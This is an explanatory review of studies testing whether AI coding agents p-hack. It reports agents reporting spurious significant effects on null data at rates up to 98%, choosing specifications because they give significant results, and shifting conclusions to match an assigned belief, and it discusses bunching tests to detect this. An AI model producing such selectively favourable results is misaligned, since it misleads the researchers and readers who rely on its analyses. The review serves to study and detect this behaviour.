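One early study is the Stanford report *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher and co-authors, February 2026), cited in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026). *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarises two early studies, probably including this one, as finding that explicit prompting could push agents into inflating their estimates, while standard or slanted wording shifted the estimates only modestly. This finding concerns the size of the estimates and doesn't establish that p-values pile up at 0.05.

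Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found that newer agents needed little encouragement to report false positives. They simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on anything, and the agents were free to choose the outcome and the details of the analysis. Asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", four agents reported p-values of 0.05 or less at these rates:

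| Agent | Share of reports with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Sound tests chosen in advance would have given false positives about 5% of the time. The false positives came from choosing an analysis after looking at the data, not from the tests themselves. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues reran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data containing no effect, and the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

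These rates still don't show that the agents responded to 0.05 in particular. The simulated trial had nine outcomes, each measured twice. Imagine an agent that runs 18 independent tests and always reports the smallest p-value, without any regard for 0.05. Its reported p-values then have the density

$$f(p) = 18\,(1-p)^{17}$$

which has no break anywhere. About 60% of its reports would be significant, yet 8.2% of them would fall between 0.04 and 0.05 and 6.9% between 0.05 and 0.06. A general preference for small p-values thus leaves no jump at the threshold, just as training on a smooth reward doesn't.

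### Bunching in reruns of a minimum-wage study

Gunsilius and colleagues did find p-values piling up just below 0.05 in another experiment. They gave GPT-6-Luna the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding on how a minimum-wage increase had affected employment. The agent reported a p-value of 0.025 on the full data. They then reset it and reran it on 3,000 random subsamples of 150 restaurants, and its p-values showed "clear bunching" just below 0.05.

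Gunsilius and colleagues used the agent's original analysis as their control. The agent had fixed it before anyone drew the subsamples, so its details couldn't respond to what a particular subsample contained. Based on this comparison, they attribute most of the bunching to the search over specifications, including the choice of how to measure employment. The agents' choices support this. For each of the four main measures of employment, and for including or omitting indicators for the restaurant chain, agents picked an option at least twice as often, and up to 12.6 times as often, when it gave the most significant result. Significance wasn't the only influence, since agents chose full-time-equivalent staff without managers 39% of the time even when another measure gave a more significant result.

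The original analysis is a good control for lumps in the p-values that come from the restaurant data, because both sets of p-values can use the same subsamples. It is less suitable for judging the size of the response to 0.05, because the reruns include many different specifications, whose p-values may have a different overall distribution even if the threshold has no effect on the agent.

The sampling scheme could also create an artefact. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.025 on the full data. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on 1,142 subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.025 or lower, and on 1,858 where it gave a higher one. They chose these numbers for statistical efficiency, so the proportions can differ from those among ordinary random subsamples. Unless the histogram corrects for this, its density may have an artificial break at 0.025. Such a break wouldn't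 explain a pile-up at 0.05, but it would make 0.025 a bad placebo cutoff.

### Placebo treatments are not placebo cutoffs

The main text of *Inference After Coding Agents* reports tests with placebo treatments, but no placebo cutoffs and no figure for the excess mass below 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies and either shuffled the record of who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so that there was no effect to find. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant result for 97.1% of 102 such datasets. This shows that the agent reports effects that don't exist, but testing whether its results cluster just below 0.05 more than below neighbouring values would require placebo cutoffs.

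The obvious candidates for placebo cutoffs, 0.01 and 0.10, are unsuitable because researchers also use them as significance levels. Values such as 0.03 and 0.07 are not conventional significance levels, and they have as many digits as 0.05. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), a study of human researchers, comes close to this kind of check. It compares the number of estimates just inside and just outside cutoffs at t-statistics of 0, −1.96 and −2.58, using several widths, and finds at most weak evidence of bunching at the conventional significance cutoff. But neither 0 nor −2.58 is a clean placebo, because estimates change sign at 0, which researchers may also care about, and −2.58 corresponds to a p-value of 0.01.

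The agents' logs can serve as another control. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 models in ten rounds, record all of them and then choose one to report. They used the logs to study how an assigned belief affects an agent's conclusions, but the logs could also be used for a bunching test. If p-values pile up below 0.05 among the reported models but not among all the fitted models, the likely cause is the agent's final choice. A pile-up among all the fitted models would be harder to interpret, since an agent may stop revising an analysis once its p-value falls below 0.05.

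Replaying an agent on subsamples of its data tests selection more directly. Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6-Luna chose its original minimum-wage analysis again in 12.6% of the subsamples where that analysis gave a p-value of 0.025 or less, and in 7.2% of the others. They used these rates to adjust the reported p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. To test for a response to 0.05 itself, an analyst could compare subsamples where the original analysis gives a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 with those where it falls between 0.05 and 0.06. A sharp fall in how often the agent chooses the analysis would suggest that it responds to the threshold, while a gradual decline would suggest a general preference for small p-values.

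These results may not carry over to other models. On the same restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was no more likely to choose an analysis when its result looked favourable, although it often reported false positives in the simulated trial. Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents with opposing views on immigration reached opposing conclusions from the same data. They reproduced the result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in the original, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

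A keyword search of preprints for bunching in analyses by AI agents found no other test on model outputs. This is weak evidence that no others exist, because the search also missed *Inference After Coding Agents*. The search did not cover bunching in models trained with reinforcement learning. For those models, the only indication that no earlier test exists is that Wang and colleagues believe theirs was the first.
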